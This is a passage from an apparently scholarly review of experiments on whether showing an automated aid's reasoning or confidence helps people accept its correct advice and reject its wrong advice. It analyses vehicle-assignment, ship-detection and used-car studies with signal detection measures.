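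The same uncertainty applies when only hits rise. If the true F had risen by four points, to 0.54, d′ would have increased by 0.23 and c would have fallen by 0.22. If it had fallen to 0.46, d′ would have increased by 0.43 and c would have fallen by 0.12. Bias and sensitivity change about equally in the first case, and the change is mostly in sensitivity in the second, but the observed false-alarm rate could easily be flat in either case.

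**An average change of zero in c can hide opposite individual changes.** Half the participants might find the charts reassuring and lower their cut-off by a third of a standard deviation, while the charts make the other half more cautious and they raise it by the same amount. From the baseline rates, the first group would then accept 88% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice, and the second group 69% and 37%. The overall rates would be 79% and 50%, almost the same as before, and the average change in c would be zero, even though every participant's cut-off had moved.

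A plot of each person's change in c can reveal such a split, but chance alone will produce some spread. With 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations per display, one person's change in c has a standard error of about 0.21. The mixed model estimates how much people differ beyond this noise if it includes a separate display effect for each person. Leaving that term out also makes the test of the average effect look more precise than it is.

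**Adding participants does not make up for having too few missions.** The per-person analysis treats each participant as independent evidence about the display. But if all participants see the same 25 wrong recommendations, and the charts make a few of these errors unusually easy to spot, that may affect everyone's results. Suppose the display's effect on the acceptance of wrong advice varies from one error to another with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the probit scale. The average effect over 25 errors then has a standard error of at least 0.08, however many people take part. With ten errors, it is at least 0.13. A t-test on participants does not account for this variation, so it can give a significant result for an effect that would disappear with a new set of missions.

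The term for missions in the mixed model accounts for these differences, but only a larger and more varied set of errors can reduce the uncertainty. To find out how many errors are needed, Samara recommends simulating the planned experiment with plausible values, fitting the intended model many times and checking the precision of the quantity of interest. In a transparency experiment, the quantities to check are δ and −γ − δ/2. The tutorial's own example tracks the precision of the intercept, which could be high even in a design that has almost no chance of detecting either change.

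## What the vehicle-assignment experiments found

Early experiments on transparency had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who saw more of an aid's reasoning accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. In one 2021 vehicle experiment, however, transparency made people worse at judging advice, and in another that year it did not improve accuracy. In most later experiments, people who saw the aid's reasoning accepted more right advice but accepted wrong advice about as often as before.

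### Conflicting results in 2021

The most discouraging result came from Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency in that experiment increased people's bias towards agreeing with the aid and reduced their correct rejections and sensitivity.

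Lower sensitivity (d′) is worse than a lower threshold for accepting advice, which alone would have left d′ unchanged. For d′ to fall while people become more inclined to agree, z(F) has to rise by more than z(H). The reasoning may have made wrong advice seem sounder, or people may have begun accepting the advice on some missions without evaluating it.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) could observe some of this checking directly. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but they lost money each time they used it. Each participant saw one of two levels of transparency, and the researchers varied how much money was at stake in each decision.

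People with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. High stakes made people check more often and reject more wrong advice. High stakes also slowed people down, but only with the less transparent display.

Loft and colleagues count reduced checking as a benefit because people saved time without losing accuracy. That is reasonable if the display gave people the information they would otherwise have got from the calculator. But people would also check less if the display merely looked convincing. Overall accuracy could then stay the same because the gains from accepting more right advice offset the losses from accepting more wrong advice.

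The effect of the stakes suggests that people can catch more of the aid's errors when they have a reason to try. However, Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of incentive four years later and found that it did not affect how well people used the advice, which weakens this evidence.

### The experiment with the 75% aid

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* gives the most detailed results. The researchers wanted to replicate three earlier experiments in which transparency had improved the use of advice. They had 131 students each complete 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one. The aid was right on 75% of the missions.

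The table gives the average results. Partial eta squared measures the size of an effect as the share of the variation that the display accounts for, after setting aside stable differences between people and the effects of other factors in the experiment. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| | Low transparency | High transparency | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
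| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Correct-rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 | No reliable difference |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Perceived workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust in the aid (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.05 |

One table in the original paper had the two hit rates swapped, which made it look as if transparency had reduced hits from 0.91 to 0.86. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) fixed this in *Correction* and listed no other changes. The paper's text and its more detailed table were already correct, so the mistake did not affect the conclusions.

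At these rates, people accepted about 68 of the 75 right recommendations per 100 missions with high transparency, compared with 64 or 65 with low transparency. They accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display. Correct decisions rose from 82.5% to 86.5%.

The low-transparency results are close to the unaided benchmark of 82–84% correct and a d′ of about 1.9, so the aid seems to have helped little. The high-transparency results are somewhat better, but practice could account for part of the difference.

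Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.48. For someone choosing between a right and a wrong recommendation side by side, this would be a modest improvement, from about 90% to 94% correct.

Together, the changes in d′ and c mean that z(H) rose by 0.31 on average and z(F) fell by 0.03, so almost the entire change was in how often people accepted right advice. The fall in c, which measures how inclined people were to agree, therefore mostly reflects the same change that increased d′, as in the earlier example where only the hit rate rises.

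The researchers warn designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. Misuse did not increase in this experiment, so it doesn't support that warning, although Bhaskara and colleagues' experiment does.

The finding that correct rejections did not change is less precise than the finding that hits rose, because each person received only 25 wrong recommendations per display. If the display's true effect on the false-alarm rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as assumed in the earlier calculation, the margin of error with 131 people is about three points. The true effect could then be anywhere from about two points fewer correct rejections to four points more.

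The smaller number of wrong recommendations also helps explain why partial eta squared is much larger for hits than for d′. The hit rate depends only on the 75 right recommendations, while d′ also includes the noise from the 25 wrong ones.

People differed greatly in how often they rejected wrong advice. Their correct-rejection rates had a standard deviation of about 0.20, and chance alone would produce only about 0.09. Some people must have caught nearly all the aid's errors while others missed at least half. The display could have helped some people and misled others without changing the average.

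Correct decisions were about a second faster with high transparency. Nearly four-fifths of them were acceptances of right advice, so the faster times mainly show that people accepted right advice sooner. They reveal little about how long people looked at wrong advice, so they are weak evidence that people examined the advice less carefully.

Trust in the aid rose slightly but stayed below the midpoint of the scale with both displays. People could therefore be inclined to accept the aid's recommendations without trusting it much.

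About half the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The reasoning display had similar effects in both groups, raising d′ by 0.30 among those who saw the confidence information and by 0.39 among those who didn't. The groups consisted of different people, so comparing them is a useful check on the result.

Gegoff and colleagues had found much the same pattern a year earlier when they compared medium with high transparency. Across their 193 participants, the hit rate was 0.88 with medium transparency and 0.94 with high, and correct rejections did not differ reliably overall. Because that experiment used a stricter definition of a hit, we can't infer from the six-point difference how much more often people accepted correct advice.

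The time saving was larger, with correct decisions taking 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. Gegoff and colleagues suggest this was because their displays used icons and graphs, whereas other studies typically presented the reasoning as text.

### Two experiments with weaker results

Tatasciore and colleagues then ran two experiments in which transparency did not reliably improve sensitivity. Both used an aid that was right 80% of the time, 50 missions per display, and a third condition in which people chose how much of the reasoning to see. The table compares only the fixed displays, and its arrows run from low to high transparency.

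| | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Tatasciore and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Tatasciore and colleagues, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 131 | 73 | 88 |
| Reliability | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Hit rate | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.92 | Rose |
| Correct rejections | 0.72 → 0.73 (not reliable) | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| d′ | 1.81 → 2.15 | No reliable change | Borderline |
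| c | −0.25 → −0.39 | −0.30 → −0.48 | Borderline |

The results of Experiment 1 look more like a simple shift in bias than those of the experiment with the 75% aid. If only the hit rate had changed, its rise from 0.88 to 0.92 would have lowered c by about 0.12, but c fell by 0.18. The larger fall implies that people also accepted somewhat more wrong advice. Correct-rejection rates were consistent with this, lowest with the high-transparency display and highest with the low-transparency one, but these differences were not statistically reliable.

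Each estimate of d′ and c used few trials, however. Each person received only ten wrong recommendations per display, and the analysis also separated high-stakes from low-stakes missions. If the researchers divided the missions evenly, each estimate used about 20 right and five wrong recommendations.

The standard correction for rates of 0 and 1 has a large effect on sets this small. Someone who judged all 25 recommendations correctly would still get a c of −0.34. Their d′ would be 3.24, the highest possible value for a set this size, so an improvement among the best participants could easily go unrecorded. With 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations, the maximum is about 4.5.

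#### Preview, mixing and practice

Tatasciore and colleagues suggested that the six-second preview before the advice appeared may have weakened the effect in Experiment 1. They suggested that mixing the two displays may also have weakened it, by keeping people from learning to use the graphs.

Experiment 2 removed both features, along with the difficulty ratings and the distinction between high-stakes and low-stakes missions. Participants could still earn a bonus for good performance. Hits again rose with high transparency, and correct decisions became faster. The results for d′ and c fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and p = 0.050).

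Those p-values come from a test of whether any of the three conditions differed. Including the third condition can make a difference between the other two harder to detect. The researchers did not directly compare high and low transparency because the overall test was not significant. But when they later calculated the difference in d′ between those two conditions for their pooled analysis, its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

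The same data therefore support two descriptions. The paper concludes that transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment, but in its pooled analysis it treats Experiment 2 as broadly consistent with earlier work. The second description is more informative about the two fixed displays because it compares them directly.

Practice may also matter. In the first block of Experiment 2, sensitivity (d′) was about the same with every display. In the last block, people using the high-transparency display had higher sensitivity than those using the low-transparency one, by 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is a different measure from d′). People may need time to learn which parts of the graphs are useful.

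This comparison involved separate groups of only about 29 people each, and the 95% interval for Cohen's d runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. The difference was significant in the last block and not in the first, but establishing that the benefit grew would require testing the two differences against each other. In the analysis, the effect of the display did depend on block order, but the researchers attribute this to people improving with every display.

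Tatasciore and colleagues also acknowledge that the third condition could have affected the results. Someone who has chosen whether to look at the graphs may use them differently when they have no choice.

#### Fewer wrong recommendations

A simpler explanation is that both experiments measured d′ less precisely. For someone who accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, the standard error of d′ is about 0.50 when 40 recommendations are right and 10 are wrong, and 0.33 when 75 are right and 25 are wrong. For the change in d′ averaged over participants, the error from this source alone is about 0.08 in Experiment 1 and 0.04 in the experiment with the 75% aid.

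The researchers had calculated that 73 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their earlier work, a Cohen's d of 0.43. But if people complete fewer missions, their individual scores are noisier, so the same true improvement in d′ produces a smaller Cohen's d. The actual chance of detecting the improvement may have been well below 95%.

This explanation fits Experiment 2 better than Experiment 1. Noise can hide a rise in sensitivity, but it doesn't explain why c fell further in Experiment 1 than the rise in hits would predict. The larger fall could also be due to chance, or the preview and mixed displays may have made people use the graphs as reassurance instead of checking them.

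### Pooling six experiments

Because their new results differed from their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined the two experiments with four previous ones that compared low and high transparency in the same task or a very similar one. For each experiment, they calculated the average difference between the displays on every outcome, and they gave more weight to experiments with more precise estimates.

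The analysis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect can differ from one experiment to another. This is sensible because the experiments differed in reliability, time limits and the order of missions. It is also the more cautious choice, because it usually produces wider confidence intervals than assuming a single true effect.

| Outcome | Pooled effect of high transparency |
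|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct-rejection rate | No reliable change |
| d′ | Higher |
| c | Further towards agreeing |
| Time for a correct decision | Shorter |
| Perceived workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability | Higher |

Sensitivity had risen in all four earlier experiments, but not in Experiment 1. The analysis of decision times left out an experiment that varied the time available. The analyses of workload, trust and usability left out Experiment 1, where people saw both displays in the same block and could not rate them separately.

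Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the pooled rise in sensitivity to hits, not correct rejections, and say that the shift towards agreement reflects this too. The pooled results for d′ and c therefore largely describe the same change, as they did in the experiment with the 75% aid. They are not evidence that transparency generally makes people accept more wrong advice, but they do not rule out a small increase or decrease.

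Researchers often leave null results unpublished, so a review of the published studies overestimates the effect. Tatasciore and colleagues explicitly wanted to avoid this, and their pooled analysis guards against it by including the group's two disappointing experiments.

But the analysis doesn't cover every vehicle experiment. Bhaskara and colleagues' experiment can't be one of the four earlier ones, because sensitivity rose in all four but fell in theirs. Loft and colleagues' finding of no gain in accuracy doesn't fit the description of the four either. The pooled average therefore shows what usually happened in the later experiments but doesn't resolve the conflict from 2021. The different result in 2021 could be due to the displays, the task or chance.

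The two newest experiments are also not fully independent, because they used the same three sets of 50 missions. The aid was wrong on 20% of those missions, so the experiments together added only 30 different wrong recommendations to the evidence, although they added 161 people. If those errors were unusually hard to spot in the graphs, that would affect the results of both experiments.

Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, co-authored both 2021 vehicle experiments and all the later ones discussed above. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2025) also compared low and high transparency, but again used vehicle missions. Most participants in the later experiments were students new to the task.

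A single group's experiments are likely to share design choices, even if the group works carefully and replicates its results. In this task, the aid always errs by omitting or miscalculating environmental factors, and finding an error usually requires comparing a graph with a map. Correct rejections might increase if the display made the discrepancy easier to see, for example by listing the factors on each route beside those the aid had included. Repeating the low- and high-transparency comparison with more students would not test this.

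## How reliability, time pressure and other conditions alter the effect

A display of the aid's reasoning helps only if people look at it, which takes effort. Theories of how people supervise machines assume that people look at information more often and more closely when they expect it to be more valuable and when it takes less effort to get. Gegoff and colleagues note that some theorists conclude it is sensible to check an aid less when it has a good record.

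If a check always reveals whether the advice is wrong, checking 100 recommendations catches 40 errors when the aid is right 60% of the time, but only 10 when it is right 90% of the time. Catching each error therefore takes four times as many checks with the better aid. Showing the aid's reasoning can make each check quicker, because bar graphs reduce the arithmetic people have to do, but it can't make errors more common. People should therefore check a trusted aid less than a doubtful one, however much the display reveals.

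The same account predicts that people will check more when mistakes have serious consequences or the aid indicates uncertainty, and less when they are short of time or have another task to attend to. The vehicle experiments tested most of these predictions. Loft and colleagues could count how often people used a calculator, but the other researchers inferred checking from decisions and response times.

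### Weak and strong aids

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 193 people to four groups of 48 or 49, each of which completed 120 missions. Two groups used an aid that was 65% reliable, and two used one that was 90% reliable. For each aid, one group saw the final scores behind the advice (medium transparency), and the other also saw how the aid had calculated them (high transparency).

The hit rate was much lower for the weak aid than for the strong one with medium transparency (Cohen's d = 1.06), but the difference was small and not statistically reliable with high transparency. The significant interaction is good evidence that the fuller display reduced the weak aid's disadvantage.

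It is less clear that disuse caused all of this disadvantage. This experiment defined a hit more strictly, so people who accepted correct advice still scored a miss if they overlooked a harmless error or suspected one that wasn't there.

The weak aid gave inaccurate information on 35% of missions and the strong aid on 10%, so users of the weak aid had more harmless errors to overlook. That alone could have lowered their hit rate. But 90 of the 120 missions were the same for both aids, including whether the advice and information were right, and the researchers found the same pattern or a stronger one when they analysed only those. So the extra harmless errors can't be the whole explanation. Suspicion of accurate information could still be part of it, since an unreliable aid gives people more reason to doubt what it tells them.

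The results for wrong advice are weaker. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of the weak aid's wrong advice and 65% of the strong aid's. With medium transparency, they rejected 67% of the strong aid's wrong advice, and the two aids did not differ reliably. People thus misused the strong aid more than the weak one only with high transparency, although they rejected the strong aid's wrong advice about as often at both levels.

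The fuller display may have helped people catch errors when they had reason to look for them, as the expected-value account predicts. However, the interaction for correct rejections was not significant (p = 0.12). The planned comparison between 76% and 65% had a reported p of 0.02, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.04. The strong aid also gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions, so each person's correct-rejection rate for it was based on at most 12 wrong recommendations.

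Average trust was 2.3 out of 5 for the weak aid and 3.1 for the strong one, and the fuller display did not narrow the gap. People therefore made better use of the weak aid's correct advice without trusting it more, as advocates of transparency had hoped.

Correct decisions were fastest when people had both the strong aid and the fuller display. They may have checked less, or the graphs may have helped them check faster. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people ignored the reasoning or read it without understanding it. They suggest tracking eye movements, or covering the information so that people must uncover each part to read it.

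*Automated decision aids* (2022) offers some evidence that people use more and less reliable aids differently. It analyses decisions with a model in which evidence for each answer builds up until there is enough for one of them. A highly reliable aid's advice seemed to feed directly into this evidence, while people treated a less reliable aid more as an adviser. People tended to trust the aid more when its advice contributed more directly. If advice counts as evidence, a highly reliable aid's wrong answer already has some evidence in its favour before anyone has looked at the graphs.

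Gegoff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which the aid was right 70% or 90% of the time. People using the more reliable aid accepted more advice without verifying it and accepted more wrong advice. Transparency made people use the advice more accurately, and its effect did not depend on the aid's reliability.

### Less time and less attention

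Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Twelve seconds was close to the average time for a correct decision in the experiment with the 75% aid. Under the shorter limit, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy but did not reduce these effects of the shorter limit.

The reasoning may still have helped people when they were rushed, even if it didn't offset the time pressure. Suppose that showing it raised d′ from 1.8 to 2.1 with a 25-second limit and from 1.3 to 1.6 with a 12-second limit. The gain would be 0.3 under both limits, and the shorter limit would lower d′ by 0.5 whether or not the reasoning was shown. To offset time pressure, the reasoning would have to help more when time is short, which would be difficult because people need time to read it.

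Timeouts may also explain part of the cost, if the researchers scored them as errors.

Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) added a second, unautomated task and reported that transparency again did not offset the harm from the added demands. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency still raised sensitivity, mainly by increasing hits, and made people more inclined to agree. But decisions were no faster, and people reported neither a lower workload nor more trust. Transparency may therefore save time and effort only in some tasks, as it does in some vehicle experiments, even where its effect on hits does not depend on the task.

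People can also fail to use the reasoning because they can't process it, even when they think it is valuable. That may be why only people with better control of their attention benefited in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*. The expected-value account doesn't require such a difference, because two people may see equal value in a check that only one can carry out. To help the person who can't, a designer has to make the display easier to read, and a stronger incentive to check may achieve little.

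### Confidence information

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 67 of the 131 participants also saw on each mission whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant the aid had a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the aid was right on 45 of the 50 where it was highly confident and on 30 of the 50 where it was somewhat confident.

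People used the confidence labels. When advice was labelled high-confidence, they accepted more right advice (91% instead of 87%) but also more wrong advice (36% instead of 26%). They made correct decisions faster (10.3 seconds instead of 12.0) and reported a lower workload. Bias (c) shifted further toward accepting advice, from −0.23 to −0.53. The partial eta squared for this shift was 0.47, compared with 0.18 for the effect of showing the reasoning. Sensitivity hardly changed, from 1.87 to 1.80.

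The table compares this with the effect of showing the reasoning, across all 131 participants.

| | Change in z(H) | Change in z(F) | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From low to high transparency | +0.31 | −0.03 | +0.34 | −0.14 |
| From "somewhat" to "highly" confident | +0.27 | +0.34 | −0.07 | −0.30 |

Higher confidence led people to accept more advice, both right and wrong, as a shift in their cut-off would. Showing the reasoning led them to accept more right advice only. At least on average, then, the reasoning did not work merely as a sign of confidence, which should have increased false alarms without raising d′.

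The difference makes sense because the label was identical on all 50 missions where the aid was somewhat confident, so it could not help anyone separate the 30 right recommendations from the 20 wrong ones. It could only indicate how readily to accept them. The graphs differed on every mission and sometimes contained the error.

The change in d′ is estimated fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.06, so a large gain or loss is unlikely. The size of the shift in c is less certain, because only five highly confident recommendations per block were wrong, and the correction for rates of 0 and 1 has a large effect with so few. Someone who judged every recommendation correctly would get a c of −0.08 on the less confident missions and −0.50 on the more confident ones, even if their cut-off had not moved. However, both raw acceptance rates rose, and these don't depend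 on the correction.

People who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't. Average d′ was 1.98 with the labels and 1.99 without, and c was −0.33 with them and −0.31 without. The researchers point out that the two labels were equally common, so greater agreement on some missions and greater reluctance on others roughly cancelled out in c.

They should not have cancelled out completely in d′. Someone who accepts advice more readily when it is more likely to be right will accept more right advice and less wrong advice over the whole block, even with the same sensitivity at each level of confidence. At the rates in this experiment, d′ would rise by about 0.1. The comparison between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.3, so it could not have detected a gain that small.

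The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment had more to gain from knowing the aid's confidence than participants in the vehicle task did. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that the pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Rejecting every low-confidence recommendation would have been a good rule for the pilots, but not in the vehicle task, where the "somewhat confident" advice was still right more often than not.

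On the missions where the aid was labelled less confident, showing more of its reasoning made almost no difference to how often people caught its errors. They rejected 74% of wrong advice with low transparency and 75% with high transparency. The researchers had also expected the labels to make the reasoning more useful, because a doubtful aid should prompt people to examine the graphs, and those with the fuller display should then catch more errors. People did take longer over these missions, so they may well have looked harder.

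### Letting people choose, and telling them to check

In both experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues included a block of 50 missions in which people could choose whether to see the fuller display. They thought that people who ask for the reasoning must expect it to be useful, so they should read it more carefully than people who are shown it without asking.

Participants asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. Of the 161 participants, 33 never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, people rated each mission's difficulty before choosing. Their ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for missions where they then chose the fuller display and 3.9 for the others. Higher stakes made no reliable difference. People chose the fuller display on 40% of high-stakes missions and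 37% of low-stakes ones.

Letting people choose whether to see the reasoning did not reliably improve d′ in either experiment. They accepted correct advice more often than when they could see only the plain display (91% versus 88% in the first experiment), but they were about as accurate as when they always saw the reasoning. In the first experiment, they also leaned further towards accepting advice than with the plain display, and they reported a higher workload than in the block without a choice.

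A large improvement was unlikely when people left the reasoning hidden on most missions. If seeing it every time raises d′ by 0.34, as it did with the 75% aid, seeing it on 41% of missions might raise d′ by about 0.14, which these experiments could easily miss. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether people read the graphs more carefully when they have asked for them. Comparing missions with and without requested graphs wouldn't answer this question either, because people requested the graphs on the missions they found harder.

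In the first experiment, people gave their ratings and made their choices before the aid gave its advice, so they could not have been responding to a suspicious recommendation. They chose the graphs when the mission looked difficult. In the second experiment, where the advice was visible from the start, 63% of those who chose the fuller display at least once said they had based their choice on difficulty. The aid is not necessarily wrong on a hard mission, so people seem to have used the graphs partly as help with a hard problem.

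Tatasciore and colleagues mention an earlier vehicle experiment in which people asked for the additional information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate. Letting people choose whether to see the information may therefore save time even if it doesn't improve their judgment.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested whether feedback improves people's use of advice. When their trust was inappropriate, participants in one group received feedback instructing them to take their time and examine the display carefully. Another group received no feedback, and everyone used both the low- and high-transparency displays. The high-transparency display improved the use of advice, but the feedback did not, and it did not increase the benefit of the display.

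The expected-value account may explain this. An instruction to check doesn't change the aid's error rate, the effort of checking or the consequences of a mistake, so people who had already decided that checking wasn't worth the effort had no new reason to change their minds. But the feedback would also fail if people looked harder and still couldn't find the errors, which may have happened on the missions where the aid was less confident.

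### Information with and without a recommendation

The graphs could improve decisions by helping people understand the aid or by doing part of the task for them. To distinguish between these explanations, Gegoff and colleagues gave 142 students either no additional information, the final scores only (medium) or the scores with the steps behind them (high). Each person completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The aid recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions.

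If the graphs only help with the arithmetic, they should be just as useful when there is no recommendation. The researchers expected them to be more useful without one, because people would have to rely on the information and would examine it more closely. Some theorists make a similar argument against giving recommendations at all, saying that recommendations take decisions away from people and encourage uncritical agreement.

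Among people who received recommendations, those who also had either form of additional information chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, roughly four or five percentage points more than the group without it, a reliable difference. Among people who received no recommendations, those with the information chose correctly on 86% of missions, which differed from the group without it by at most about two points, and not reliably. The information therefore seemed to help only when it accompanied a recommendation, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

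That pattern suggests that the graphs do more than help with arithmetic, but the evidence is limited. The interaction between information and recommendations was not significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment did not establish that the graphs helped more in one block than the other. The information was also wrong on about a third of missions, so even without a recommendation, people could be misled by taking the shorter bars as advice.

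People given high information, which included the steps behind the aid's scores, were not reliably better than those given medium information at choosing the vehicle or at judging whether the information was accurate. This counts against the idea that people benefit from following the aid's calculation, which should make errors easier to find. The high-information group did decide faster, in 15.7 seconds instead of 19.9, and reported a lower workload and more trust, as one would expect if the display made the task easier.

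The 2023 experiment found a higher hit rate with high than with medium transparency, but only under its stricter definition. The 2025 experiment scored the choice of vehicle and the judgment of the information separately, and neither improved reliably. It had only 48 people in each of these groups, about half as many as in 2023, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

The verify-or-guess model fits most of these results. If people use the graphs to confirm advice, they need a recommendation first, and the final scores may be enough to confirm it. But checking the final scores would not expose an error that made them support the wrong plan.

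Inattention alone doesn't explain why people accept wrong advice. In the 2025 experiment, people correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 93% of missions with recommendations and 94% without. Calling it accurate every time would have been right on only about two-thirds of missions. The small difference between having recommendations and not having them was significant, which suggests that recommendations slightly reduce scrutiny. But participants had to judge the information on every mission, which gave them a reason to check it that operators may not have in ordinary work. About half the errors were harmless, so someone who spotted one still had to redo the calculation to find out whether the other vehicle was better. For example, a missing rain symbol on a graph can show that the aid left out the rain, but not what the score would have been with the rain included.

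## Results from other tasks, including explanations by AI systems

In the vehicle experiments, people who saw the aid's reasoning usually accepted more right advice and about as much wrong advice as before. Other researchers have shown an aid's reasoning to people looking for hostile ships, judging the prices of used cars, checking news claims or solving mazes. In most of these tasks, people also accepted wrong advice about as often as before, or more often. The clearest exception was the maze task, where a mistake in the reasoning was easy to see and proved that the advice was wrong.

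### Hostile ships and collision courses

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 126 people to find the one hostile ship among six. Participants moved their own ship and watched how the others responded, because the hostile ship would either approach the participant's ship or copy its movements. From the sixth move on, an aid highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile and was right about 87% of the time. Half the participants also saw a one-line reason, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

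Showing the reason raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale but did not improve accuracy. People accepted 74% of wrong advice with the reason and 68% without it. Their acceptance of right advice, calculated from the overall rates, was about 90% in both groups. Based on these figures, d′ was slightly lower with the reason (about 0.6 instead of 0.7), and the bias towards accepting advice was stronger (c of about −1.0 instead of −0.8).

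However, each person completed only 16 trials with the aid, so they received about two wrong recommendations each. The 95% confidence interval for the change in acceptance of wrong advice runs from a decrease of about 8 points to an increase of about 20, so we can't conclude much about misuse from this experiment.

Participants seem to have read the reason, because they paused longer when it first appeared. The reason may have added little, since people who picked the right ship also named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, whether or not they saw it. It was also hard to check, because the 15 moves were over and participants could compare the count only with their memory of several ships moving at once.

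Another option is to tell people, before they use an aid, what it takes into account. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tried this with an aid that advises a navigator to turn left or right to avoid a collision. Navigators normally turn right and pass behind the other ship, but a left turn is sometimes better. Because people in an earlier study had often refused advice to turn left, the researchers changed the aid to give weight to the rule about turning right, and explained this to 72 new participants. They accepted 61% of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48% in the earlier study.

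This comparison doesn't isolate the explanation's effect, because the aid's algorithm and the scoring also changed, and no group used the new aid without the explanation. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85% to 68%, so people may also have become better at judging the advice. Even so, they accepted only 72% of right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. The paper's abstract reports better performance, but according to its general discussion, the ships missed each other by no more than before.

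In the second experiment, which had a proper control group, all 56 participants received the explanation of the aid's inputs, and half also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. Participants who saw the confidence figure accepted 76% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice, compared with about 75% and 51% for those who didn't. If real, these differences would mean a stronger bias towards accepting advice and a somewhat poorer ability to tell right advice from wrong. However, neither difference was significant, and each participant received only eight wrong recommendations.

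The confidence figures may have varied too little to help people tell hard problems from easy ones. They ranged from 65% to 80%, while the aid was right on 58% of the hardest problems and all of the easiest. People still accepted less advice on the hard problems (64%) than on the easy ones (81%), so they could apparently recognise difficulty without help.

These results are more discouraging than the wider literature on automation. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on the aid. Greater dependence on a good aid could explain the gain in accuracy.

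### Used-car prices with advice from a language model

Mishra and colleagues report their used-car experiment in enough detail to calculate both d′ and c. They gave 240 people 16 listings each, with photographs, specifications such as mileage and year of registration, and the asking price. Participants decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three independent experts had already judged every listing, and their judgments served as the correct answers.

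GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, assessed each listing three times: once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. The verdict from the combined assessment served as the advice and was right on 75% of the listings. Participants received no feedback and had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds before moving on.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60. One group saw only the combined verdict, and another also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The other two groups saw the same verdicts as the first two, with a short explanation of each. This design allows comparisons between people with and without explanations, and between people with and without the separate verdicts, each averaged over the other factor. The rates below come from the paper, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

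| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | −0.51 |

#### The effect of explanations

Explanations increased acceptance of right advice by a significant 4.7 points and acceptance of wrong advice by a nonsignificant 2.3 points. This resembles the result from the vehicle experiments, but there, with the 75% aid, z(H) rose by 0.31 while z(F) fell slightly. Here, z(H) rose by 0.14 and z(F) by 0.06, so d′ rose by 0.08 and c fell by 0.10. If the rise in d′ had come only from a higher hit rate, c would have fallen by about 0.04. The estimates therefore suggest that people became readier to accept advice in general, with at most a small improvement in judging it.

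Mishra and colleagues tested whether explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently and found no significant interaction (the paper reports both p = 0.40 and p = 0.39). The 95% confidence interval for the change in d′, roughly converted from log odds, runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. Sensitivity may not have changed, or it may have improved by nearly as much as it did with the 75% vehicle aid.

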